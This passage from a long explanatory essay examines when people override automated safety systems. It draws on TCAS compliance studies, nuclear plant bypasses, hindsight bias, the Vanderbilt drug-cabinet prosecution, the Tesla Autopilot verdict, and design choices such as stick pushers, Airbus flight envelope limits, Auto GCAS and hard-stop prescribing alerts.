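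A crew about to land beside another aircraft has a good reason to doubt an advisory to climb. Following it means abandoning the landing, and the pilots can often see the other aircraft. When an advisory would have reversed their direction during a parallel approach, only 7 percent of American crews complied, compared with 47 percent in other situations. American rules allow a crew to disregard an advisory if the pilots have definitely seen the other aircraft and can stay clear of it, or if they believe that complying would be dangerous.

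Abandoning a landing also has risks. In one European case, an aircraft abandoning its landing crossed the path of another taking off from a perpendicular runway. The collision-avoidance system, TCAS, gave both crews instructions 14 seconds before the aircraft were at their closest. Both crews followed them precisely, and the aircraft passed 300 feet apart vertically. An unnecessary instruction to climb away from a runway could create a similar conflict, so ignoring such an instruction may occasionally help.

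But seeing the other aircraft can't explain all the non-compliance. Pilots are less likely to see each other in time at high altitude, where aircraft approach each other faster, yet by the strict test only 4 of 28 crews above 29,000 feet correctly followed an order to climb. Pilots can also look at the wrong aircraft, as IFATCA warns, or in the wrong part of the sky, as the instructor did at Überlingen.

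Even when a TCAS order is necessary, two other things keep collisions rare. If both aircraft have TCAS, the second crew may move out of the way even if the first does not. Aircraft are also small compared with the space around them, so two that come dangerously close usually still miss.

In the 2007–08 data, crews disregarded 19 of the 46 orders to climb or descend. In all 19 cases the other aircraft had no TCAS, so the first of these protections was missing. Most of these other aircraft were probably small ones flying below the controlled airspace, without a controller to separate them from the airliners and business jets above. Eurocontrol judged that all 19 orders were needed to resolve a possible collision risk. It blamed non-compliance for five very close encounters, in which the aircraft passed within half a nautical mile horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

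One business jet had just left a small airport when TCAS ordered it to climb. Another aircraft was half a nautical mile away, with only 50 feet between them in altitude. The pilot stayed level, even after TCAS ordered a faster climb, and the two aircraft passed 50 feet apart vertically and a quarter of a nautical mile apart horizontally. The same pilot had ignored an order to climb in a similar encounter two minutes earlier.

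The pilot's reasons are unknown. Eurocontrol observed that pilots who often receive orders because of traffic below the controlled airspace tend to treat those orders as a nuisance. A pilot who ignores a correct order and never sees the other aircraft is unlikely to learn how close the two came.

### How much not following raises the risk

Because collisions are rare, researchers compare how far apart the aircraft passed. In the 2007–08 data, the average vertical gap was 860 feet when crews followed an order to climb or descend and 330 feet when they did not.

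That comparison exaggerates the effect of obeying, because all the orders that crews disregarded came below 3,500 feet, where aircraft often fly closer together. Below that height, the average gap was 440 feet when crews obeyed and 330 feet when they did not. The extra 110 feet still matters, since TCAS is designed to produce a 300-foot gap there and about half the crews that disregarded their orders ended up with less.

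The later European data suggest the same, but the samples are tiny. By the second test, crews that followed an order to descend passed 393 feet from the other aircraft on average (five cases), those that responded weakly passed at 336 feet (three), and those that didn't respond passed at 250 feet (nine). The single crew that went the wrong way passed within 69 feet. Orders to level off show no such pattern. By the strict test, climbing crews classed as flying the opposite way had the widest gaps, probably because they levelled off late but at their assigned altitude, 1,000 feet from the other aircraft, so those gaps don't justify disobeying. According to FlightGlobal, Eurocontrol admitted that its radar study was "not well placed" to determine directly whether non-compliance makes flying less safe.

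Simulation can test encounters too dangerous and rare to observe in sufficient numbers. Londner and Moss simulated nearly four million, mostly ones in which aircraft would come very close unless somebody acted. They measured safety with the *risk ratio*:

risk ratio = probability of a near-collision with TCAS / probability of a near-collision without it

A near-collision meant two aircraft passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. A ratio of 0.2 would mean that TCAS removes 80 percent of the risk, and a ratio of 1 would mean that it makes no difference.

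As expected, the ratio rose when the simulated pilots complied less often. It rose again when the researchers replaced a single average compliance rate with a separate probability for each encounter, based on how real pilots had responded in similar situations. The second rise occurred because pilots were least likely to comply in many of the encounters where compliance mattered most.

The same average compliance rate can produce different numbers of near-collisions, depending on which orders pilots follow. Suppose, in a hypothetical set of 1,000 encounters, that 500 milder ones each have a 2 percent chance of a near-collision and 500 more dangerous ones each have a 10 percent chance. Suppose also that following an order removes 90 percent of the risk. If pilots comply 66 percent of the time in both groups, we would expect about 24 near-collisions. If they comply 80 percent of the time in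 the milder group and 52 percent in the more dangerous one, the average is still 66 percent, but we would expect about 29.

This is evidence against the idea that pilots ignore only the orders that don't matter, but it isn't conclusive. The researchers used real encounters, most of them safe, to estimate how pilots respond, then applied those probabilities to dangerous encounters. Pilots who realize they are in danger might comply more often. The simulation also left out parallel approaches, where disregarding an order is often reasonable.

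The best evidence suggests that following climb and descend orders reduces the risk of collision and that many crews follow them badly. It does not show how likely a given disregarded order is to end in a collision, or how many orders crews were right to disregard.

### Nuclear plants and uncounted rescues

There is even less evidence for nuclear plants. In the early 1990s the NRC began collecting cases of human error across plants, and its *Preliminary Special Study Report on Human Performance in Operating Events* (1992) drew on visits to plants after 17 events. Hodges (1994), in *Request for Review and Comments*, commented on a draft study of events in which staff had bypassed or defeated emergency safety systems. In 1995 the NRC reported on safety features that staff had wrongly bypassed.

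To learn what share of bypasses are wrong, researchers would also need to count every bypass, including routine ones for tests and repairs, and every time operators stopped an emergency system that had started unnecessarily.

Rescues are also hard to count because operators often save a plant by doing something that the automatic systems don't do at all, which isn't an override. At Davis-Besse in 1977, the crew wrongly stopped emergency injection, and about 20 minutes later they ended the leak by closing a valve by hand. A tally of events would have to record both a harmful override and a rescue, but the rescue isn't evidence in favour of the override. Such cases don't show that people need the power to stop a safety system, since the Davis-Besse crew needed only the power to close a valve.

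In a nuclear reactor, an override would truly help if it stopped injection that was about to crack the steel vessel, and the NRC made an exception for this case after Three Mile Island. There seems to be no public count of how often operators have had to do this. Nobody could count the emergencies that operators ended with the air hose at Illiopolis either, because they could use it without leaving a trace.

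### What researchers have counted in each field

Medicine is the only field where reviewers have judged large samples of overrides, both right and wrong, but they called an override "appropriate" if the decision was reasonable for the patient, whether or not it prevented an injury. In the other fields, researchers have mostly counted how often people override a system, and those counts don't show how much harm the overrides caused or prevented.

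| Field | What researchers counted | Share harmful | Share helpful | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision orders, core European airspace (Michalski and Drozdowski) | About 1,030 orders; crews did not respond to or opposed 10%, and followed 31% too weakly | Not measured | Not measured | Why crews did not comply |
| Collision orders near major European airports (Eurocontrol) | 46 orders to climb or descend; crews did not follow 19 | No collisions, but five very close encounters | None reported | Whether pilots had seen the other aircraft |
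| Collision orders near American airports (Londner and Moss) | 80,955 orders to climb or descend; crews did not follow 44% | Not measured | Not measured | How many orders crews were right to disregard |
| Medication alerts, Boston intensive care | 2,448 overrides, reviewed against patients' charts | 18.4% inappropriate, usually without injury | 81.6% appropriate | How many injuries the overrides caused |
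| Infusion pump soft limits | Alerts in 13.7 million infusions; nurses overrode 92.9% | Not measured | Not measured | What happened to the patients |
| Machine guards, Germany | Protective devices; an estimated third tampered with | Not measured | Not measured | Injuries per bypassed guard |
| Nuclear emergency systems | Selected events that included a bypass or human error | Unknown | Unknown | Total number of bypasses, and how many protected the plant |

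## Whether "operator error" is the right verdict

Even a complete count of harmful overrides would not show who was to blame for them. Two weeks after Three Mile Island, the Los Angeles Times ran a headline blaming the accident "primarily on human error". A later account from the National Academies, the American scientific advisory bodies, attributed it to poorly trained or incompetent operators, but also to machinery that was hard to handle and a regulatory process that had lulled managers into neglecting their responsibilities.

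"Operator error" can describe a cause or assign fault. When someone overrides a correct system and harm follows, the override is by definition one of the causes. Whether the operator was at fault depends on what he knew, how his employer had trained him and what else he could have done.

### Design and management behind the operator

The sociologist Charles Perrow wrote a paper on organisational problems for the President's Commission on Three Mile Island. He recalls in IEEE Spectrum's *A Career That's No Accident* that, as he read the reports, he began to see that "the problem went much deeper" than broken machines and careless operators. He set out his explanation in *Normal accident at three Mile Island* (1981) and then in a book, *Normal Accidents*.

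Perrow argued that two properties together make some accidents unavoidable. A system has complex interactions when its parts affect each other in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. It is tightly coupled when one failure quickly leads to the next, with little slack to stop it. Three Mile Island had both properties. A stuck valve raised the water level shown on the gauge that operators used to look for leaks, and water in the loop began to boil within six minutes. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they arise from the system's design, even if they are rare.

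Ohio University's *Book Review* explains that these properties also place conflicting demands on operators. Operators must be free to act promptly on their own judgement because nobody can predict the interactions, but someone must also control their actions centrally because each one quickly affects the rest of the plant. Perrow thought no organisation could fully meet both demands, and that society should abandon, shrink or redesign the most dangerous systems of this kind.

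The British psychologist James Reason took a less pessimistic view. He distinguished *active failures*, the mistakes of people at the controls, from *latent conditions*, weaknesses that designers, managers and regulators leave in a system, sometimes for years. At Illiopolis, connecting the emergency air hose to the wrong reactor was an active failure. The latent conditions included the hose, the lack of any sign downstairs that a reactor was running, and the elimination of the group leader position. If a company only replaces the operator, these conditions remain.

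Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher, asks investigators to work out why an action made sense to the person at the time. People rarely come to work intending to cause an accident, so an action that looks absurd afterwards usually fitted what they could see and what they were trying to do. At Three Mile Island, the operator Edward Frederick saw a rising water level and had learned that letting the system fill completely was a serious mistake. An investigator who stops at "he should not have cut the flow" has not yet found anything to fix at the plant beyond Frederick's own conduct.

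*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) explains why investigators and the public may stop at "operator error". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human absorbs the blame for an accident they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation. As evidence, Elish cites press coverage of Three Mile Island, including an Associated Press article that opened with the operators' mistakes and mentioned only at the end that the plant's design had made it hard to control.

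Elish also quotes the President's Commission, which wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. This is weaker evidence, because the commission's "people-related" problems explicitly included the organisations that built, ran and regulated nuclear plants.

The idea also needs some adjustment for overrides. The operators at Three Mile Island had plenty of control over the injection pumps but misunderstood the state of the reactor. Prosecutors charged only the operator in Tempe, where engineers had restricted the braking before the trip. Her control was more limited, although she could probably have prevented the crash by watching the road.

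### How knowing the outcome changes the judgement

People who judge an override after an accident know the outcome, which the operator could not know when making the decision. Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003) tested how much knowing the outcome affects judgment.

Students at two Israeli universities read roughly 150-word descriptions of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Each description came with four possible outcomes. One group did not learn what had happened. Each of the other four groups read that a different outcome had occurred, so three of those four had false information. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the description.

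Students who did not know the outcome gave the British a 33.8 percent chance of winning and the Gurkhas 21.3 percent. Those who read that the British had won put the British chance at 57.2 percent, and those who read that the Gurkhas had won put the Gurkhas' chance at 38.4 percent. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, which allowed 24 such comparisons. In all 24, students who had read that an outcome happened rated it more likely than students who did not know the outcome, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

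The students' beliefs about who had won also affected which facts they thought mattered. On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who believed the British had won gave 5.78 to a sentence explaining that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses", while those who believed the Gurkhas had won gave it 4.11. Similarly, the hot drain pipe at Three Mile Island stands out to a reader who knows that the valve was stuck open, but the shift supervisor was used to warm readings there.

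In a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students the outcome and asked them to answer as if they did not know it. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher on average than students who did not know it. In a third, with 94 students, those who knew the outcome guessed how students elsewhere had answered without knowing it. Their guesses were 8.7 points too high by the same measure. An expert witness who says what a reasonable operator would have realized has much the same task.

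Attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three. One from 2021, with 890 participants, repeated the second experiment and found a clear effect. Two smaller replications, from 2024 and 2025, found no effect, and their evidence is hard to dismiss entirely. Researchers have found hindsight bias in many other settings over fifty years, so it is probably real, although its size in any particular inquiry is uncertain.

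A hindsight shift of about 11 points matters most in close cases. It could easily turn "he might have noticed" into "he should have noticed", but it is too small to account for the blame placed on a pilot who lands despite 15 warnings. Only 2.1 percent of Fischhoff's students who were told an outcome called it certain.

Documents written before an accident offer some protection against hindsight bias. Bert Dunn's memo of February 1978 described the danger of cutting injection more than a year before Three Mile Island. Because the operators never received his advice, the memo is evidence against his employer and partly excuses the crew.

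### Whether Three Mile Island was unavoidable

That memo also supports an objection to Perrow. In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, Hopkins (2001) argues that management failures, especially failures to pass on information, readily explain the accident. In his view, Perrow's theory applies to few accidents, and Three Mile Island, its standard example, is not one of them. He also notes that Perrow wanted to move blame away from front-line operators, and that an explanation based on management does this equally well.

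Perrow's defenders could reply that every large organisation receives many warnings and learns only later which ones mattered. Fischhoff quotes Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian who studied the attack on Pearl Harbor, as writing that a military signal is "always crystal clear" after the event.

But the warnings before Three Mile Island were unusually specific. Dunn had studied the Davis-Besse event, identified the mistake, and proposed a rule that would have prevented it at Three Mile Island. Hopkins therefore has the better argument about this accident. He has not ruled out that complex plants sometimes fail in combinations nobody foresaw, and Perrow's theory may still be right about those cases.

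If Perrow is right, better management cannot make the most dangerous systems safe enough. If Hopkins is right, a company can prevent such accidents by making sure warnings reach the people who need them.

### Error, risk-taking and recklessness

Attributing overrides to the operator's circumstances can go too far. A manager who ignores a warning also has a budget, a deadline and a boss, and so does the official who regulates him. If such pressures excuse the operator, they may excuse everyone. Peter Pronovost and Robert Wachter, who reconstructed the UCSF overdose, argued in 2009 that hospitals should keep a no-blame approach to innocent slips but penalize clinicians who persistently ignore sensible safety rules, such as those on hand washing.

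Many hospitals and airlines try to draw this line with a *just culture* policy, which bases the response on the person's conduct rather than the amount of harm. A common version, developed by the engineer and lawyer David Marx, uses three categories.

| Conduct | What it means | Usual response | Example on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human error | The person did something unintentionally | Support the person and fix what made the error easy | Misreading a speed limit sign |
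| Risk-taking | The person chose to do it, but did not see the risk or thought it was justified | Coach the person and remove the reasons for the shortcut | Driving slightly too fast because everyone else does |
| Recklessness | The person knew the risk was serious and unjustified, and went ahead | Discipline | Racing past a school as the children leave |

An override is usually deliberate, so it seldom counts as a pure error. Whether it was risk-taking or recklessness depends on what the person believed, which is often the hardest thing to prove. The technicians at Sterigenics chose to skip the gas washes but thought an empty chamber was safe, so they took a risk without recognizing it. They would have been reckless if they had known about the remaining gas and opened the door anyway.

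Dekker's main concern about such policies is who gets to apply them. An employer that classifies its own worker's conduct has an interest in the result, because blaming a reckless employee suits it better than blaming a badly designed cabinet.

### The drug cabinet at Vanderbilt

On 26 December 2017, Charlene Murphey, 75, was recovering from a brain bleed at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville when she went for a scan. She was claustrophobic and asked for something to calm her, so a doctor ordered Versed, a sedative. RaDonda Vaught, an experienced nurse who was helping out on the ward and training a new colleague, went to get it from an automated drug cabinet.

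The cabinet normally released drugs that a pharmacist had approved for the patient. Vaught typed "VE" and did not find Versed, because the cabinet listed it under its generic name, midazolam. She used the override function, which gave access to many more drugs, and typed "VE" again. The first result was vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. She injected Murphey with it and left, and Murphey died the next day.

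The most detailed public account is the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018), which lists federal inspectors' findings beside the hospital's response. The doctor's order reached the cabinet system at 2:47 p.m., a pharmacist approved it at 2:49, and Vaught withdrew the vecuronium at 2:59. The screen displayed a warning, in a red box, that overrides were for urgent orders. Vaught told investigators that she had read the mixing directions on the back of the vial without checking the name again. Staff called an emergency team to the scanner at 3:29.

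The cabinet's restriction was correct in the sense used here. Nobody had ordered vecuronium for Murphey, so without the override, Vaught would have had to find the sedative under its other name or ask the pharmacy.

Prosecutors charged Vaught with reckless homicide and abuse of an impaired adult. They described the override as reckless and made it a foundation of the homicide charge, according to KFF Health News' *In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death*. They also argued that she had missed other signs. Versed is a liquid, while vecuronium is a powder that has to be mixed, and the vial's cap had a warning that the drug was a paralysing agent.

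Federal inspectors found that the hospital's failures had put all patients in "immediate jeopardy". The hospital listed vecuronium as a high-alert drug in its policies but did not specify how, or how often, nurses should monitor patients who received such drugs. It had not thoroughly analysed all the causes of the death. Staff told the inspectors that barcode scanning, which might have caught the wrong drug, was still pending in radiology.

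The hospital had also concealed the error, according to KFF Health News. It did not report the error to state or federal regulators, though the law required it to, and it told the medical examiner that Murphey had died of natural causes. It dismissed Vaught and reached a settlement that barred the family from discussing the death. Regulators learned of the error months later from an anonymous tip. At the trial, a state investigator testified that the health department believed Vanderbilt carried "a heavy burden of responsibility", yet the state penalized only Vaught.

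The charge of recklessness depends heavily on how routine the overrides were. Vaught said that nurses used them every day and that Murphey's care alone had required at least 20 in three days (Michigan Public, 2022). She said the hospital had told nurses to use overrides to get around delays caused by a new records system. That is the defendant's own account, but a former colleague called by the prosecution testified that all the nurses were having delays and could use overrides to get past them. The hospital's medication safety officer also testified that the cabinets had technical problems (University of Florida, 2022).

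The number of overrides in the cabinets' records would settle the matter, but nobody seems to have published it. *Avoiding the blame game in preventing medical errors*, from the American patient safety organisation ECRI, points out that the inspectors did not discuss it either, and that a seemingly unusual bypass would look different if nurses did the same thing all day.

On 25 March 2022 the jury convicted Vaught of gross neglect and negligent homicide, a lesser offence than the reckless homicide that prosecutors had charged. Under Tennessee law, recklessness means consciously disregarding a serious and unjustified risk, whereas criminal negligence means failing to notice one that the person should have noticed. On the homicide charge, the jury therefore convicted her of something closer to a grave error than to recklessness, which most just culture policies would not punish. A judge later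 sentenced her to three years of probation.

The American Nurses Association feared the case would set a dangerous precedent and called for a just culture, according to McKnight's, a trade publication. It worried that nurses who fear prison will hide their mistakes. Vaught had told the doctors about her mistake as soon as a colleague showed her the vial.

Kelman (2022), in *At US Hospitals, a Drug Mix-Up Is Just a Few Keystrokes Away*, describes similar mix-ups elsewhere as "anything but rare". Vanderbilt removed vecuronium from the override list in March 2018 but kept a similar drug, rocuronium, available for emergencies. After the inspection, it also required staff to type "PARA", for "paralyzing agent", to find any drug of this kind. Either change would probably have prevented Vaught's mistake, even if she had been no more careful.

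### Dividing the blame in Benavides v. Tesla

A criminal court can only convict or acquit the people prosecutors charge, whereas a civil jury can divide responsibility, as one did in Florida in August 2025.

On 25 April 2019 George McGee drove a Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo at about 62 mph while reaching for a phone he had dropped. He crashed into a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, both of whom were standing beside it. The car had Autopilot, Tesla's system for automatic steering and speed control. Tesla argued that McGee had overridden the speed control by keeping his foot on the accelerator. The verdict does not establish whether the car would have stopped if he had left the pedal alone, so it is unclear whether he overrode a correct system.

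Jurors found Tesla 33 percent responsible, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), and McGee responsible for the rest. Michigan Public (2025) reported total compensatory damages of $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to $243 million.

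Tesla says a pre-trial agreement caps punitive damages at three times its own share of the compensatory damages. That cap would be $129 million, which would reduce Tesla's total to $172 million. The plaintiffs say the cap is three times everyone's compensatory damages, which also come to $129 million. That would make the cap $387 million and leave the $200 million punitive award intact.

The trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, and both sides were still filing arguments in autumn 2026. Tesla maintains that the driver, McGee, caused the crash through recklessness and that the car had no defect (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The plaintiffs answer that the jury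 heard enough evidence to conclude that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects contributed to the crash (*Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026).

The Washington Legal Foundation, which supports Tesla, argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that punishing the company makes no sense when the jury held the driver primarily responsible. But a small share of the responsibility does not rule out serious misconduct. If a company knowingly misled drivers about what a car could do, it could deserve punishment even for crashes in which the driver was more to blame. The parties dispute whether Tesla did this.

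### Would another trained person have done the same?

Safety researchers use a *substitution test*, proposed by the aviation psychologist Neil Johnston and adopted by Reason, to separate an operator's own fault from the effects of the situation. They imagine replacing the operator with someone who has the same training, sees the same displays and works under the same rules and pressures. If that person would probably have done the same, punishing the operator will do little to prevent a repeat.

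Fischhoff's third experiment shows why it is risky to ask colleagues after an accident what they would have done. It is better to ask people who do not know the outcome, or to look at what others did before the accident. The table applies the test to overrides with some evidence of this kind.

| Override | Evidence about other trained people | Would another person have done the same? |
|---|---|---|
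| Cutting injection at Three Mile Island | Five licensed operators at Davis-Besse took part in the same decision or accepted it | Very probably |
| Descending against TCAS at Überlingen | A crew in Japan had done the same, but the Tupolev's own copilot questioned the descent | Probably, with the same manual and training |
| Skipping the gas washes at Sterigenics | Among ten employees interviewed, only managers and senior engineers knew that an empty chamber needed washing | Very probably |
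| Using the cabinet override at Vanderbilt | Vaught and a former colleague described overrides as a normal way around delays | Probably |
| Not reading the name on the vial at Vanderbilt | Similar mix-ups have happened elsewhere, but checking the drug's name is basic nursing practice | Probably not |
| Landing Garuda 200 despite the warnings | The copilot twice called for the captain to abandon the landing | Probably not |

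Vanderbilt appears twice because the test applies to actions rather than people. The prosecution focused on Vaught's override, which was probably the more ordinary of her two actions. Her failure to read the label is better evidence of individual fault, though a barcode scanner might have caught the mistake.

Passing the test does not make an action safe or acceptable. If every worker in a plant bypasses the same interlock, each of them passes, and the plant may still explode. Managers can conclude from a pass only that disciplining one worker will not solve the problem, because the next one is likely to bypass the interlock too.

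## Design rules for who can override what

If the next trained worker is likely to make the same override, a company has to change the equipment or the rules for using it. Designers can make an override harder, slower, temporary or impossible. Each choice prevents some harmful overrides but may also prevent a helpful one.

### A pusher the pilot can overpower

On 12 February 2009, Colgan Air Flight 3407, a Bombardier Q400 turboprop, crashed into a house near Buffalo, New York. The FAA case study *Bombardier DHC-8-400* records that the crash killed all 49 people on board and one person on the ground.

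The aircraft had stalled, meaning its wings had met the air at too steep an angle and lost much of their lift. The Q400 had two protections against stalling. As the aircraft approached a stall, a *stick shaker* rattled the control column to warn the pilots. If the aircraft got closer still, a *stick pusher* drove the column forward to lower the nose. FlightGlobal reported that the pusher was designed so that pilots could overpower it. If a faulty sensor sets off the pusher near the ground, the pilot can therefore hold the nose up.

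The crew let the aircraft get too slow on the approach. Their instruments showed the problem in time to correct it, but neither pilot reacted. When the stick shaker started, the autopilot disconnected and the captain pulled the column back, though he should have pushed it forward. According to Plane & Pilot, the aircraft pitched up, rolled 45 degrees to the left and then rolled back to the right, at which point the stick pusher activated. It activated three times, and each time the captain kept pulling.

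The shaker, which is meant to help crews prevent a stall, had started earlier than it needed to because the crew had turned on a switch for icing conditions. The switch raised the warning speed by 20 knots, but ice had hardly affected the aircraft, so there was still some margin when the warning came. NTSB's *Colgan Findings* (2022), a list of the 46 findings from the official investigation, attributes the stall to the captain's pull in response to the shaker.

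Accounts differ on whether the captain could still have recovered. The FAA writes that pulling the column fully back put the aircraft into a stall "from which recovery was impossible". But Wings' *Evidence pins crash on pilot errors* reports that investigators said he should have been able to recover. The NTSB called the pusher's action a proper step in a stall recovery and found that overriding it had made the situation worse. Its finding that the accident "was not survivable" refers to the impact. The FAA and Wings accounts are compatible if recovery was possible when the pusher first acted and became impossible as the captain kept pulling. The pusher was therefore probably correct, although the findings do not identify when recovery became impossible.

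Some stalls affect the tail instead of the wing, and pilots recover from those by pulling back. The airline's winter training included a video about tail stalls, but the NTSB thought it unlikely that the captain was attempting that recovery. It found his response consistent with startle and confusion. His training had not covered recovery from a full stall, and the NTSB said that this accident and others showed that pilots need training on what the pusher does.

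If a pilot can override a protection by pulling hard, the design relies on the pilot to do so only when the protection is wrong. But a frightened pilot can pull just as hard as one with good evidence of a faulty sensor.

### Limits the pilot normally cannot exceed

Airbus took a stricter approach with the A320, which entered service in 1988. In this *fly-by-wire* aircraft, computers read the pilot's stick and move the control surfaces. They normally keep the aircraft within a *flight envelope*, a set of limits on speed, bank, structural load and the angle at which the wing meets the air. If the pilot pulls the stick fully back, the computers raise that angle only to a limit short of a stall. With working sensors, a pull like the Colgan captain's would probably not have stalled an Airbus.

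Boeing's fly-by-wire airliners, the 777 and 787, let the pilot override their safety limits. The controls become heavier near a limit, but a pilot who pulls or turns hard enough can exceed it. This could help in an emergency the designers did not foresee, such as when the pilot has to risk overstressing the aircraft to avoid hitting a mountain.

Airbus argues that pilots can immediately use all of the aircraft's safe performance if they do not have to worry about exceeding its limits. When an Airbus A320 lost both engines over New York in January 2009, its captain landed it on the Hudson River. The NTSB found that the aircraft's automatic protection had let him pull the stick fully back without risking a stall.

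Firm limits depend on accurate sensors, however. On Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying off Western Australia in October 2008, one of three air data units sent false readings of the wing's angle. The computers twice pitched the nose down, injuring more than 100 people. Pilots can defeat the limits by switching off some of the units that feed the computers, but they can't do so in the first second of a dive.

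The limits can also disappear when sensors fail. In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, another A330, over the Atlantic. The loss of reliable speeds confused the crew and made the computers switch to a mode that had no firm protection against stalling. One of the pilots pulled back on the stick, and the aircraft stalled. The crew did not recover despite repeated stall warnings, and all 228 people on board died.

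Accident totals cannot show which philosophy is safer, because Airbus and Boeing fleets also differ in age, routes, airlines and much else. Individual cases show more clearly that firm limits prevent mistakes like the Colgan captain's but can do harm when the sensors are wrong.

### Automation that acts first

Both kinds of protection respond to a pilot who is flying badly. Automation can also carry out the whole emergency manoeuvre unless the pilot cancels it. In 2009 Airbus introduced an autopilot on the A380 that flies TCAS resolution advisories, and later offered it on other models. The crew can disconnect it and fly by hand.

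If the crew is slow or undecided, the autopilot now follows the advisory by default, which should prevent many of the late and weak responses in the European radar data. But it will also follow unnecessary advisories, including some on parallel approaches that a crew would have good reason to disregard. It might not have helped at Überlingen, because the Tupolev's commander was already pushing the column forward by hand when the advisory to climb came.

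The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, prevents fighter pilots from flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system predicts collisions by combining the aircraft's position and performance with a digital map of the terrain. At the last instant before a predicted collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. The pilot does not have to act but can override the system.

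Before Auto GCAS, F-16s had six different manual warning systems, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. A pilot who has blacked out in a hard turn cannot respond to a warning. A student training with the Arizona Air National Guard blacked out this way, and his aircraft dived towards the ground until Auto GCAS began to pull it up. He regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled up harder.

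In December 2026, Lockheed Martin's Israeli chief executive said the anti-crash system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. This is the latest count, and the company's page gives the same total, but parts of that page date from around 2019, so the count may not include every recent save.

The number is plausible. Fabara (2012), in *Keeping the warfighter safe*, cites 34 crashes of US Air Force F-16s into terrain between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. That is about 2.6 crashes a year, while Auto GCAS has been credited with about one save a year since late 2014. The fleets and flying hours differed, so the comparison shows only that the claimed number is not higher than one would expect. Some of the pilots credited as saves might have recovered without help, although an unconscious one very probably would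 not have.

Engineers limited false alarms by making the system wait until the last instant to act. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* describes a requirement that it activate only when needed to prevent a collision with the ground. A pilot who intends to pull up will normally have started by then, so if the aircraft is still heading for the ground, the pilot is probably unaware of the danger or unable to respond. An airliner could not wait as long, because its structure is not built for a 5 g pull-up.

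The override in Auto GCAS is also well designed. It lets a pilot who knows that the terrain map is wrong cancel the manoeuvre, without the risk that an unconscious pilot will cancel it by mistake. A disoriented pilot could still cancel a necessary manoeuvre because he may be confident but wrong. The count of saves does not measure how often pilots have overridden the system or how often it has pulled up unnecessarily.

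### A prescribing block that delayed treatment

Hospitals have more time to decide than fighter pilots do, so they might be able to safely forbid the most dangerous drug combinations outright. Brian Strom and colleagues (2010) tested this at the University of Pennsylvania with warfarin, a blood thinner, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the antibiotic in the UCSF overdose. The two drugs can cause severe bleeding when taken together.

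The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 doctors and nurse practitioners to two groups. When a member of the intervention group ordered one of the drugs for a patient on the other, a "nearly hard stop" blocked the order. The control group had no block. According to Penn Medicine, the clinicians ordered either drug 8,826 times, which produced 342 alerts. The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

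| Group | Alerts | Desired responses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly hard stop | 194 | 111 | 57.2% |
| Control | 148 | 20 | 13.5% |

The block changed far more decisions than an ordinary medication alert usually does. But after six months the university's review board stopped the trial because four patients had waited for drugs they needed, two for warfarin and two for the antibiotic. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*.

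It is unclear whether the delays injured anyone. Penn Medicine's announcement said none of the four patients was harmed, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that the block "actually hurt people". The study called the delays clinically important.

At the control group's rate, about 26 of the 194 blocked orders would have received the desired response anyway. The block therefore changed about 85 decisions and delayed treatment for four patients, or one for every 21 changed decisions. The trial did not measure how many bleeds those 85 decisions prevented, so it cannot show whether the block did more harm than good. It does show that even a combination doctors should almost never prescribe has exceptions, which can be common enough to appear within months.

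Edrees and colleagues found, however, that when doctors could override alerts that had once been hard stops, they usually did so, and nearly always wrongly. A reasonable compromise is to keep the block but let a pharmacist release the drug within minutes. The pharmacist would need to review the patient's case afresh, which did not happen at UCSF.

### Automation that crews needed to defeat

A faulty automatic system on the Boeing 737 MAX caused two crashes. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

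Boeing had added software called MCAS to make the new model handle more like earlier 737s when the nose was high. If the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too steep, MCAS tilted the *stabilizer*, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It relied on one sensor at a time. On both flights that sensor read too high, so MCAS pushed the nose down when the aircraft was in no danger of stalling.

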